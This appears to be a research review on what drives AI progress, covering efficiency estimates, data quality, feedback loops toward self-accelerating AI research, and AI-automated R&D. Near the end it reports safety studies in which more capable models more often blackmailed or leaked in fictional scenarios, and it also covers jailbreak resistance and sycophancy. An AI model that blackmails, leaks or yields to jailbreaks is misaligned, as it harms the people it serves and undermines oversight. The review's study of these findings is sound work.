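The first two ranges are 95 percent intervals, the third covers results from different model families, and the last two are 80 percent intervals. The first is much wider than the interval in the original paper because it uses updated data. Ho is somewhat more confident because different approaches all point to rapid progress. But the five estimates are not independent, since Ho worked on three of them and all five depend on incomplete public data about released models.

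Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about what compute itself does. The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues uses the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is the effect of compute and b is everything else. They estimated k within three families of Llama models, because the models in each family share algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

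The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. Extra compute raised scores less among the Llama 3.1 models, so more of the same overall improvement is attributed to better methods. Overestimating the effect of compute therefore means underestimating the effect of methods, and vice versa. Ho and colleagues do not know why the Llama 3.1 family differs.

Ho and colleagues also applied other methods to the same collection of scores:

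| Method | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Effect of compute estimated from all models together | 2.7× |
| Effect of compute estimated within Llama families | 6× |
| Later models compared with earlier ones of similar capability | 10× (median) |
| Effects of compute and release date estimated together | 20× |

The first method probably gives too low a figure. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so it attributes to compute some of the gains that came from methods. The last method uses release dates to try to separate the two, which is difficult because both improved over the same years. The third depends on only a few models at each level of capability, and its results range from 2 to 400. To take an extreme case of such a comparison, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that gap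 would imply an implausible 244-million-fold gain.

Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on which models are compared. Ho and colleagues find a gain of 6 times per year when they follow the most capable models and about 9 times when they follow the most efficient ones. Distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, can also distort the estimate. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of BERT, the model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute. The usual figures leave out the compute used for the larger model, so part of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from this uncounted compute.

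The 2024 paper was also narrower than the later estimates because it covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model in post-training, for example by rewarding correct answers to problems, and benchmark scores reflect some of these gains. Ho estimates the gain from early reasoning models at about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. There is too little public data on post-training compute to give a reliable trend, which is one reason Ho's figure of 10 times a year is a judgement.

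Benchmark scores could exaggerate progress if developers train their models to do well on particular tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had reported results with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant and was small compared with the roughly 0.55 units that leading models gain each year. So there is little sign that training for specific tests explains the high estimates, although developers may also train for tests whose results they don't publish. Whitfill also objects that treating all laboratories as equally good at any given date could make an estimate several times too high or too low.

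These rates determine whether methods have mattered as much as compute. Training compute has grown by a factor of about 5 a year, so if algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, it supplies about 41 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. The share is 53 percent at a factor of 6 and 59 percent at a factor of 10. Across Ho's range of 2 to 50, it runs from 30 to 71 percent. The estimates are consistent with methods mattering as much as training compute, but too imprecise to show which has contributed more.

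### Better algorithms or better data

If algorithmic efficiency grew 10-fold each year, it would have grown about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. Ho finds it hard to believe that design changes alone could explain such a gain, because the two models' algorithms are not very different. DeepSeek-V3 uses only part of its network for each token and handles word order differently, but both models are transformers.

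One explanation is that most of the progress comes from better data. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Beren Millidge has made the best argument for this. Early language models learned from web pages that nobody had carefully selected. Developers now filter this text, choose the mix of subjects and add synthetic data generated by other models. Much of the new material closely resembles the tasks developers want their models to perform, so a model can do much better on those tasks with the same design and compute.

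Developers' spending suggests that they think data matters. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments in which models learn by attempting tasks. This spending doesn't establish how much of the total gain in capabilities came from data. The small Phi models, trained largely on synthetic and carefully selected text, are another example of good data reducing the compute needed.

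In the 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues attributed 17 percent of the improvement from a 2012 model to GPT-3 to using data more efficiently, and only 2 percent to using parameters more efficiently. This fits Millidge's argument but only weakly supports it. A model may need less data because the data is better or because its algorithm learns more from the same text, and the equation cannot separate these effects. Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse the result.

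The second finding counts against the simple claim that distillation accounts for most of the measured progress. If it did, leaving out distilled models should lower the estimate, but when Ho and colleagues left them out, the estimate rose from about 5 times a year to about 6. Distillation could explain most of the measured rate only if many of the remaining models were secretly distilled too. This is possible, because developers often don't disclose distillation and many recent models have learned from unknown amounts of synthetic data.

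The third comes from comparing outcomes. The 700-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report for matching GPT-2 at predicting text is much smaller than the millionfold gain implied by Ho's estimate. Data chosen to teach mathematics or programming should improve scores on tests of those skills much more than it improves prediction of ordinary text. If data matters a great deal, it would therefore produce such a gap, but post-training algorithms could too, and Ho's figure is itself very uncertain.

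Ho concludes that data quality is an important part of the explanation but doubts that it accounts for everything. He also takes seriously the possibility that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. He thinks data fits the most recent evidence better, because capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Researchers could separate the explanations more directly by training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute each time. Comparing the results across datasets would measure the contribution of data, and comparing them across designs would measure that of algorithms.

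If Millidge is right, some of what analysts call algorithmic progress depends on money and compute. Developers pay specialists to write training examples. They also use existing models to generate synthetic text, which takes inference compute that the usual figures for training compute leave out. Researchers still decide which data to collect and how to use it, but their ideas would account for less of the gain than the efficiency estimates suggest.

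### Estimating the contribution of researchers

The estimates so far measure better methods, without asking how many researchers it took to produce them. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, include researchers directly. Their model is a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard equation in economics:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A is productivity. The exponents are elasticities, so 10 percent more researchers would raise output by about 8 percent, and 10 percent more computing power would raise it by about 2 percent.

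Douglas and Verstyuk calculated K from American investment in computers, the falling price of computation and how quickly old machines wear out. They used the number of computer scientists and systems analysts in the United States for L. They compared the model with counts of AI papers and patents, chess ratings, and results on standard language and image tasks. They also built their own index, the Aggregate State of the Art (ASOTA), from 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset. The index rises when a model improves on the best result for a task or when researchers introduce a new task.

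Douglas and Verstyuk based the elasticity of 0.8 for researchers on spending by American firms that provide research and development services, not on data about AI. Pay accounts for about 80 percent of the value added by these firms, and Douglas and Verstyuk used the rule that an input's elasticity equals its share of spending, as Cunningham and colleagues also do. Douglas and Verstyuk then adjusted only the overall level of the curve to match each measure of progress. Their model accounts for 88 percent of the variation in papers, 93 percent in patents and 73 percent in ASOTA.

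Douglas and Verstyuk still name Moore's law, the rapid improvement in computer chips, as the primary driver of AI progress, because an input's contribution to growth is its elasticity multiplied by its own growth rate. Computing power doubled about every two years, which at an elasticity of 0.2 is enough to double output every ten years, about the rate at which papers and patents grew. For researchers to contribute as much, their number would have had to double every eight years. An extra one percent of researchers can therefore add four times as much to output as an extra one percent of computing power, even though computing power has driven more of the growth. They conclude that the need for skilled researchers grows as Moore's law slows.

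It is doubtful that this applies well to current AI laboratories. Compute and infrastructure made up about 58 percent of Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses, which by the same rule would leave at most 0.42 for researchers and everything else. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's compute bill includes the cost of serving customers, but an industry in which pay accounts for 80 percent of the value is still a poor match for a company that spends most of its money on compute.

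The measures of output also favour the number of researchers as an explanation for progress. A field with twice as many researchers will probably publish more papers, file more patents and produce more benchmarks, even if its systems improve no faster. New benchmarks raise ASOTA. The index and the other benchmark measures doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers did over the full period. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing power grew, although their model holds that share constant. They point to Nvidia's revenue, which rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

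A headcount also doesn't measure how much difference exceptional researchers make. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that average ability has stayed the same, because pay in these occupations has exceeded other wages by a steady margin since 1970. Studies could test the effect of talent more directly by following researchers who move between laboratories, or by comparing places before and after a change in migration rules. But even a good comparison between laboratories could understate the effect, because if rivals quickly copy a new method, the whole field advances and the laboratory that hired its inventor gains little lead.

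### What AI researchers believe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been if only half as much of a given input had been available over the previous decade. The five inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computation, work on training datasets, funding and progress in algorithms.

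Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computation would have slowed AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. But they thought halving any of the five factors would have slowed it substantially, and the estimates were fairly close together. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress.

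The ranking is less informative because the question about computing differed from the others. Respondents had to suppose that computing costs had fallen only half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the price had actually fallen 100-fold, they would have to imagine a tenfold fall, with the same money buying a tenth as much compute as it actually did. Halving funding would only halve what a laboratory could buy. Computing could therefore have ranked first simply because respondents had to imagine losing more of it.

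Some respondents also seem to have misunderstood the task. Grace and colleagues received many more answers of 0 percent (no effect) and 100 percent (all progress lost) than they expected. The inputs overlap too. Funding pays for researchers and computers, and researchers use computers to improve algorithms, so a respondent could count the same loss for several inputs.

"Half as much progress" is especially ambiguous for algorithms. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain. Half of that could mean an 11,000-fold gain, which would make little difference, or, on a logarithmic scale, a gain of about 150-fold. A respondent who read the question the first way could reasonably rank algorithms near the bottom of the list and still believe that they had mattered as much as compute.

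## The case that money and AI's own contribution drive the rest

Developers pay for computing power and researchers out of the same budgets, and knowing which of the two matters more would not explain why both have grown so fast. One explanation is that developers have far more chips and staff than in 2020 because investors gave them far more money to spend. A related claim is that AI now contributes to its own progress, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and staff, and also do some of the research for their successors.

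### Money as a common cause

When one cause increases two inputs together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Suppose capability has an elasticity of 0.5 to compute and 0.5 to researchers, and every round of funding lets a developer double both. Capability then doubles each time. An analyst who compares capability with compute alone will find an elasticity of 1, twice the true figure, and comparing it with researchers alone will produce the same error. Analysing both inputs at once doesn't separate their effects if they always grow in step.

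The real inputs come fairly close to this, because laboratory staff and the world's stock of AI chips have each grown two- to threefold a year. Higher spending also accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Someone who shares Moravec's view could reply that investors became willing to spend this much only after cheaper computing made AI useful.

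Investment also explains the growth of a single developer better than the growth of the whole field. In a July 2026 post about the efficiency of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI wrote that demand for models was growing faster than computing capacity. If manufacturers cannot quickly make more chips, extra money mostly raises prices and moves chips from one developer to another. Obstacles to construction can also delay spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

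### Revenue and investors' expectations

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI data that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Anthropic is an outlier whose revenue has grown roughly tenfold a year since 2023. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 2.6 times its operating expenses for all of 2025, so customers could now pay for much more of its growth. But AI laboratories in general have financed most of their spending with outside investment.

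An investor who buys shares today is paying for models that the company may release in two years, so it is hard to tell whether money causes capability or the reverse. The money may buy the chips that make those models possible. But the investor may also have heard about promising results inside the company, which would have led to better models even with less money. Or a new method may have raised everyone's expectations at once. In each case funding rises before capability, so the order of events does not establish the cause.

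Revenue is somewhat easier to interpret because customers mostly pay for models that already exist, though it also grows as customers adopt models that have been available for a while. Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of how a developer's financing costs change when its models improve, which would measure the effect of capability on budgets more directly.

More capable AI could also fund further progress by enlarging the whole economy, but there is little sign of this yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. At present, better AI brings in money for further progress mainly through the finances of AI companies.

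### How feedback loops add up

Cunningham and colleagues work out when loops like these would cause what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress gets faster even though the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. The strength of each arrow in their graph is the elasticity of the variable it points to with respect to the variable it starts from.

Their simplest model has one loop. Researchers improve algorithms, and the algorithmic efficiency already reached affects how quickly they find further improvements. Suppose this effect has an elasticity of 0.5. When efficiency quadruples, researchers add twice as much efficiency each year as before, but the base is four times as large, so the growth rate halves. The growth rate rises only if the elasticity is above 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, it is well below 1, because ideas get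 harder to find.

A second loop appears once AI systems help with research. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find more improvements to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues combine loops as they combine paths, by multiplying the elasticities along each one and adding the results:

total feedback = (efficiency → improvements) + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → improvements)

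For example, suppose the first arrow is 0.4, the second 1 and the third 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.9, and growth gradually slows. If models become more useful for research and the third arrow rises to 0.7, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up. Progress can therefore accelerate without AI systems fully automating research. Full automation would not guarantee acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

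The elasticities can also fall as AI progresses. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the compute that step needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI systems quickly improve one part of the process until another part limits progress. Shortages of researchers, data or any of the three kinds of compute could have the same effect.

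### Calibrating the research loop

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI systems working as researchers, and experimental compute into a single quantity called research effort. Let a be the elasticity of improvements to existing efficiency and r their elasticity to research effort. Let x be the elasticity of research effort to capability, and c the elasticity of capability to efficiency. Progress accelerates if

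a + r × x × c > 1.

As long as a is below 1, this is the same as

r/(1 − a) × x × c > 1.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r/(1 − a) | Return to research: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, when both are steady | 1 |
| c | Percentage rise in capability for a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency | 6.5 |
| x | Percentage rise in research effort for a 1 percent rise in capability | Unknown |

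The return to research is 1 because Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and research effort to triple each year. The 6.5 is their estimate of the elasticity of capability to training compute. Because they define capability as e to the power of ECI, x is roughly the proportional rise in research effort for each ECI point. The threshold is therefore

x > 1/(1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. For progress to accelerate by itself, replacing the older model with the newer one would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 percent.

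The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, according to a survey in the April 2026 system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. If all of that gain came over the 16 points, each point added ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09, or about 9 percent. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required nearly a twelvefold gain.

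The fourfold figure is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The survey also concerns people's work, while research effort includes experimental compute, which did not become more productive in the same way. But an average over 16 points could fail to show a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point is now worth more.

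The return to research is also uncertain. The threefold growth in efficiency is a 2024 estimate for pre-training. If we instead use Ho's later guess of tenfold growth, the return rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 0.07, below the estimated 0.09, which would reverse the conclusion. But tenfold growth may not fit the other inputs. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute grew fivefold, an elasticity of 6.5 would imply a rise of about 25 ECI points a year, but the best score has risen by 14. If training compute has barely grown lately, the same calculation gives 15 points, which is close to the actual rise. Whether the research loop has passed the threshold could therefore depend on how much training compute has grown since 2024, and developers have published little about that.

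An error in the estimated growth of research effort could move the threshold the other way. Cunningham and colleagues don't know how developers divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI systems, and their staff figures include people who do no research. If research effort grew fivefold a year, the threshold would be about 0.23. The elasticity of 6.5 is better measured, but using it here assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as an equal gain in training compute. That assumption would be wrong if many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale.

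### Adding the money loop

Cunningham and colleagues leave revenue out of this calculation because they expect economic loops to work more slowly. Their full condition adds the loops that run through budgets. In one, higher capability brings in money, which buys training compute, which raises capability further. They don't put numbers on this condition, but we can make a rough estimate from the figures above.

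If revenue triples each year while the best ECI score rises by 14 points, log revenue grows by ln(3)/14 ≈ 0.08 per point. Multiplying by 6.5, the elasticity of capability to training compute, gives about 0.5. The research loop gives 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6. Each is well below 1, but together they sum to about 1.1, enough for self-sustaining acceleration in the model.

Both numbers are probably too high. The money figure assumes that all revenue growth comes from better models and that revenue determines the whole budget, and the research figure uses the fourfold survey result. The condition also assumes that developers can turn money into compute without pushing up the price of chips. Still, two loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress can do so together, so a calculation that leaves out money may miss an acceleration.

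### Capability and efficiency as separate requirements

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, enough weak AI systems could replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would do the work of a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli's model therefore requires AI systems to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and to produce more work on those tasks per unit of inference compute. If they take on new tasks too slowly, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if their efficiency improves too slowly, a fixed supply of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

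Each requirement has a return that must exceed 1. For efficiency, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07. For the share of tasks that AI systems can do, the return is 3.45. Tadepalli calculated this from the growth of METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks METR uses, after removing the growth due to extra training compute. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published estimates. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws, and the return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent.

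Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent is not a forecast, because it depends on the chosen ranges. The model also leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, and it assumes that the share of tasks AI systems can do will keep growing as it has. It tests whether progress would eventually accelerate if past trends continued, whereas Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether AI's contribution is already large enough. Both results depend heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. In Tadepalli's model, knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the result, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs combined.

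### How much research AI systems already do

The share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running models for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch post that Cunningham and colleagues quote. To grow that much, the share must have started at 1 percent or less, and OpenAI has not revealed the final figure. The increase is good evidence that OpenAI finds coding agents useful, but it measures an input to research rather than the resulting progress.

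Cunningham and colleagues explain how to estimate x from this kind of spending. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by the value of a more capable system relative to a larger number of systems. They put this relative value at 0.15 to 0.3, based on older studies of different tasks. For x to reach the threshold of 0.15, a developer would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI systems if the relative value is 0.3, and all of it if the value is 0.15.

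Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's research work its own models do. The index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, rates tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work Claude led rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but was fully autonomous in none. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. The company published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

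The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the work gets done. A task that Claude leads may still take a long time if someone has to check the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

Data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, come closer to measuring speed because Codex's code is public. Epoch AI studied 41 of the project's main contributors. Three AI models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI added up the middle estimates to measure each person's daily work.

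| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of unassisted work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

On 8 percent of working days in the latest quarter, a contributor produced more than an unassisted engineer could have in 24 hours. The rise from around 1 percent in late 2025 is better evidence than the change since early 2025, because the early 2025 figure comes from only about two such days. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. The three models' estimates also differed, with the highest typically 2.5 times the lowest.

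### From more code to faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on their research output. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard production function gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the output. This figure changes little if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other, but it changes more if AI leads programmers to write more code for the same task. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, research output is only about 2 times what it was. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it.

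Anthropic gave a more modest account of its overall progress in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It said that AI's contribution was well short of a sustained doubling of the pace, and that the gains were concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. Kwa thinks both findings can be true because overall progress also depends on compute. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that progress grows with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. Progress would then be only about 1.8 times as fast with 2.8 times the output, and doubling the pace would require 3.5 times the output. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders cannot test this explanation. Its statement also predates the August figures in its automation index.

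A randomised experiment would be more convincing, but such experiments are becoming harder to run. METR (2026) paid programmers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. A growing number refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, which would make its estimates of the gain too low.

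### What agents achieve on their own

METR (2026) tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes between May 2024 and April 2026. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500.

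METR then gave each agent the record-holding program from March 2026, 32 chips for experiments, and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1 percent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent faster. Spending $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4 percent at the estimated human rate.

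The agents did better than people on small budgets, but their returns soon flattened. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which people catch up, and put it at $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. Returns may have flattened because current agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and running an agent longer adds little once it has found most of them. Many of the changes the agents tried were small adjustments to numerical settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60 percent of Opus 4.8's.

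The dollar figures are less reliable than the flattening because they depend on how much people would need to spend for each 1 percent gain. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if they needed $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most agents' costs, and METR thinks a better setup would be cheaper but would probably not produce a much larger gain. The starting program already included some improvements found by AI, which left fewer easy ones. The results also come from a single contest, on a model far smaller than commercial ones.

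OpenAI reports a more favourable experience with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it credits with autonomously making several efficiency gains in the software that runs the company's models. However, OpenAI chose which successes to publish, while METR reported all six of its runs. This kind of software is also a promising area for agents because they can quickly check whether a change has made it faster.

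Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even agents that matched human researchers might not speed up progress in proportion to their numbers. Millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Models of AI progress usually leave out this limit.

On the other hand, METR's test may understate how much AI can contribute, because its agents worked alone. Anthropic's index suggests that people are still closely involved in most AI-assisted research. Researchers who choose the ideas and leave the testing to agents might achieve more than either could alone. METR considers this possible but has not measured it.

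## Two views of what moves safety research forward

One view is that safety improves largely as models improve. Its supporters argue that AI systems that can do part of the research on capabilities may also be able to do part of the research on safety. They also argue that more capable models follow instructions better and are better research subjects, because some dangerous behaviour is too slight in weak models to study. The opposing view is that safety needs its own people, money, compute and access to models, because greater capability leaves some safety problems unchanged and makes others worse.

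### Safety scores that rise with capability

If capability brings safety with it, more capable models should do better on safety benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for the chat models of the time. They collected the scores of 26 models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then combined the 12 results into one capability score per model:

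capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models' scores as far apart as possible while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. The score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

Next, Ren and colleagues adjusted the safety benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They repeated the comparison using training compute instead of capability for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate.

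| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages | QuALITY | 89% | 92% |
| Recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | ETHICS | 82% | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% | 83% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% | 80% |
| Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% | 34% |
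| Resists prompts that people wrote to get around its refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31% | −15% |
| Does not just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% | −91% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so the first four tests behave like capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues put about half of the safety benchmarks they examined in this group.

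A high correlation can arise in two ways. Capability may make models safer, since a model that knows more will repeat fewer misconceptions. Or the benchmark may be an ordinary knowledge test that somebody has labelled a safety test. QuALITY, for example, is a reading test that entered the safety literature because researchers used it in experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

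Calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, illustrates the difference. In language models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20 percent. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if it is no better calibrated.

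Ren and colleagues still saw a need for safety research, and they recommended working on problems that persist or grow as models scale. They used the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a short version of the argument whose title borrows from Sutton's essay, advises researchers to "Focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale." The correlations also describe how models happened to differ in 2024. If the developers of the most capable models also did the most safety training, some of the apparent effect of capability on safety is due to that training.

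### The same question for newer models

Later work confirms that many safety tests partly measure capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability scores than to one another, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was strongly negative. A safety score that capability predicts well, whether positively or negatively, is a poor guide to how much safety work went into a model. The overall pattern was the same for models released before and after October 2024.

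One of the benchmarks, BBQ, asks questions such as who is strong when a man and a woman go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may name the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ as their only bias result.

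Desai and colleagues also found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. A general claim that capability makes models "safer" is hard to assess when better results on one safety test can come with worse results on another.

There is less evidence about agents, which carry out tasks with tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the capability of about 20 models from 2024 and 2025 with two knowledge tests. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 (on a scale from −1 to 1) with success at multi-step retail tasks, but only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios.

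When Wang and colleagues added newer models, for a total of about 40, the correlation for blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16 and the one for jailbreaks rose to 0.34. Both changes could be due to chance. In the same study, two safety measures seemed to trade off among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the relationship disappeared among 18, which shows how little a small sample can establish.

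A model's developer seems to matter more than its capability for how it ranks on safety tests. After adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in ranks on the blackmail test and more than half on the jailbreak test. Among models from the same developer, capability and safety were nearly unrelated on average. We would expect this if developers' own safety work made a difference, but Wang and colleagues had no data on that work, and developers differ in many other ways.

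Other benchmarks give mixed results. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that more capable agents are safer when they operate computers over many steps, especially among proprietary models, and suggests safety tuning as one of the reasons. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models, including some of the newest, apply human rights to people's actual circumstances. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 points higher on safety. So capability reliably improves what models know about safe or ethical conduct, but it has no consistent relationship with how they behave.

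### Models that do safety research

Better models could still advance safety indirectly, by doing the research. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Anthropic reports that the agents did better than human researchers.

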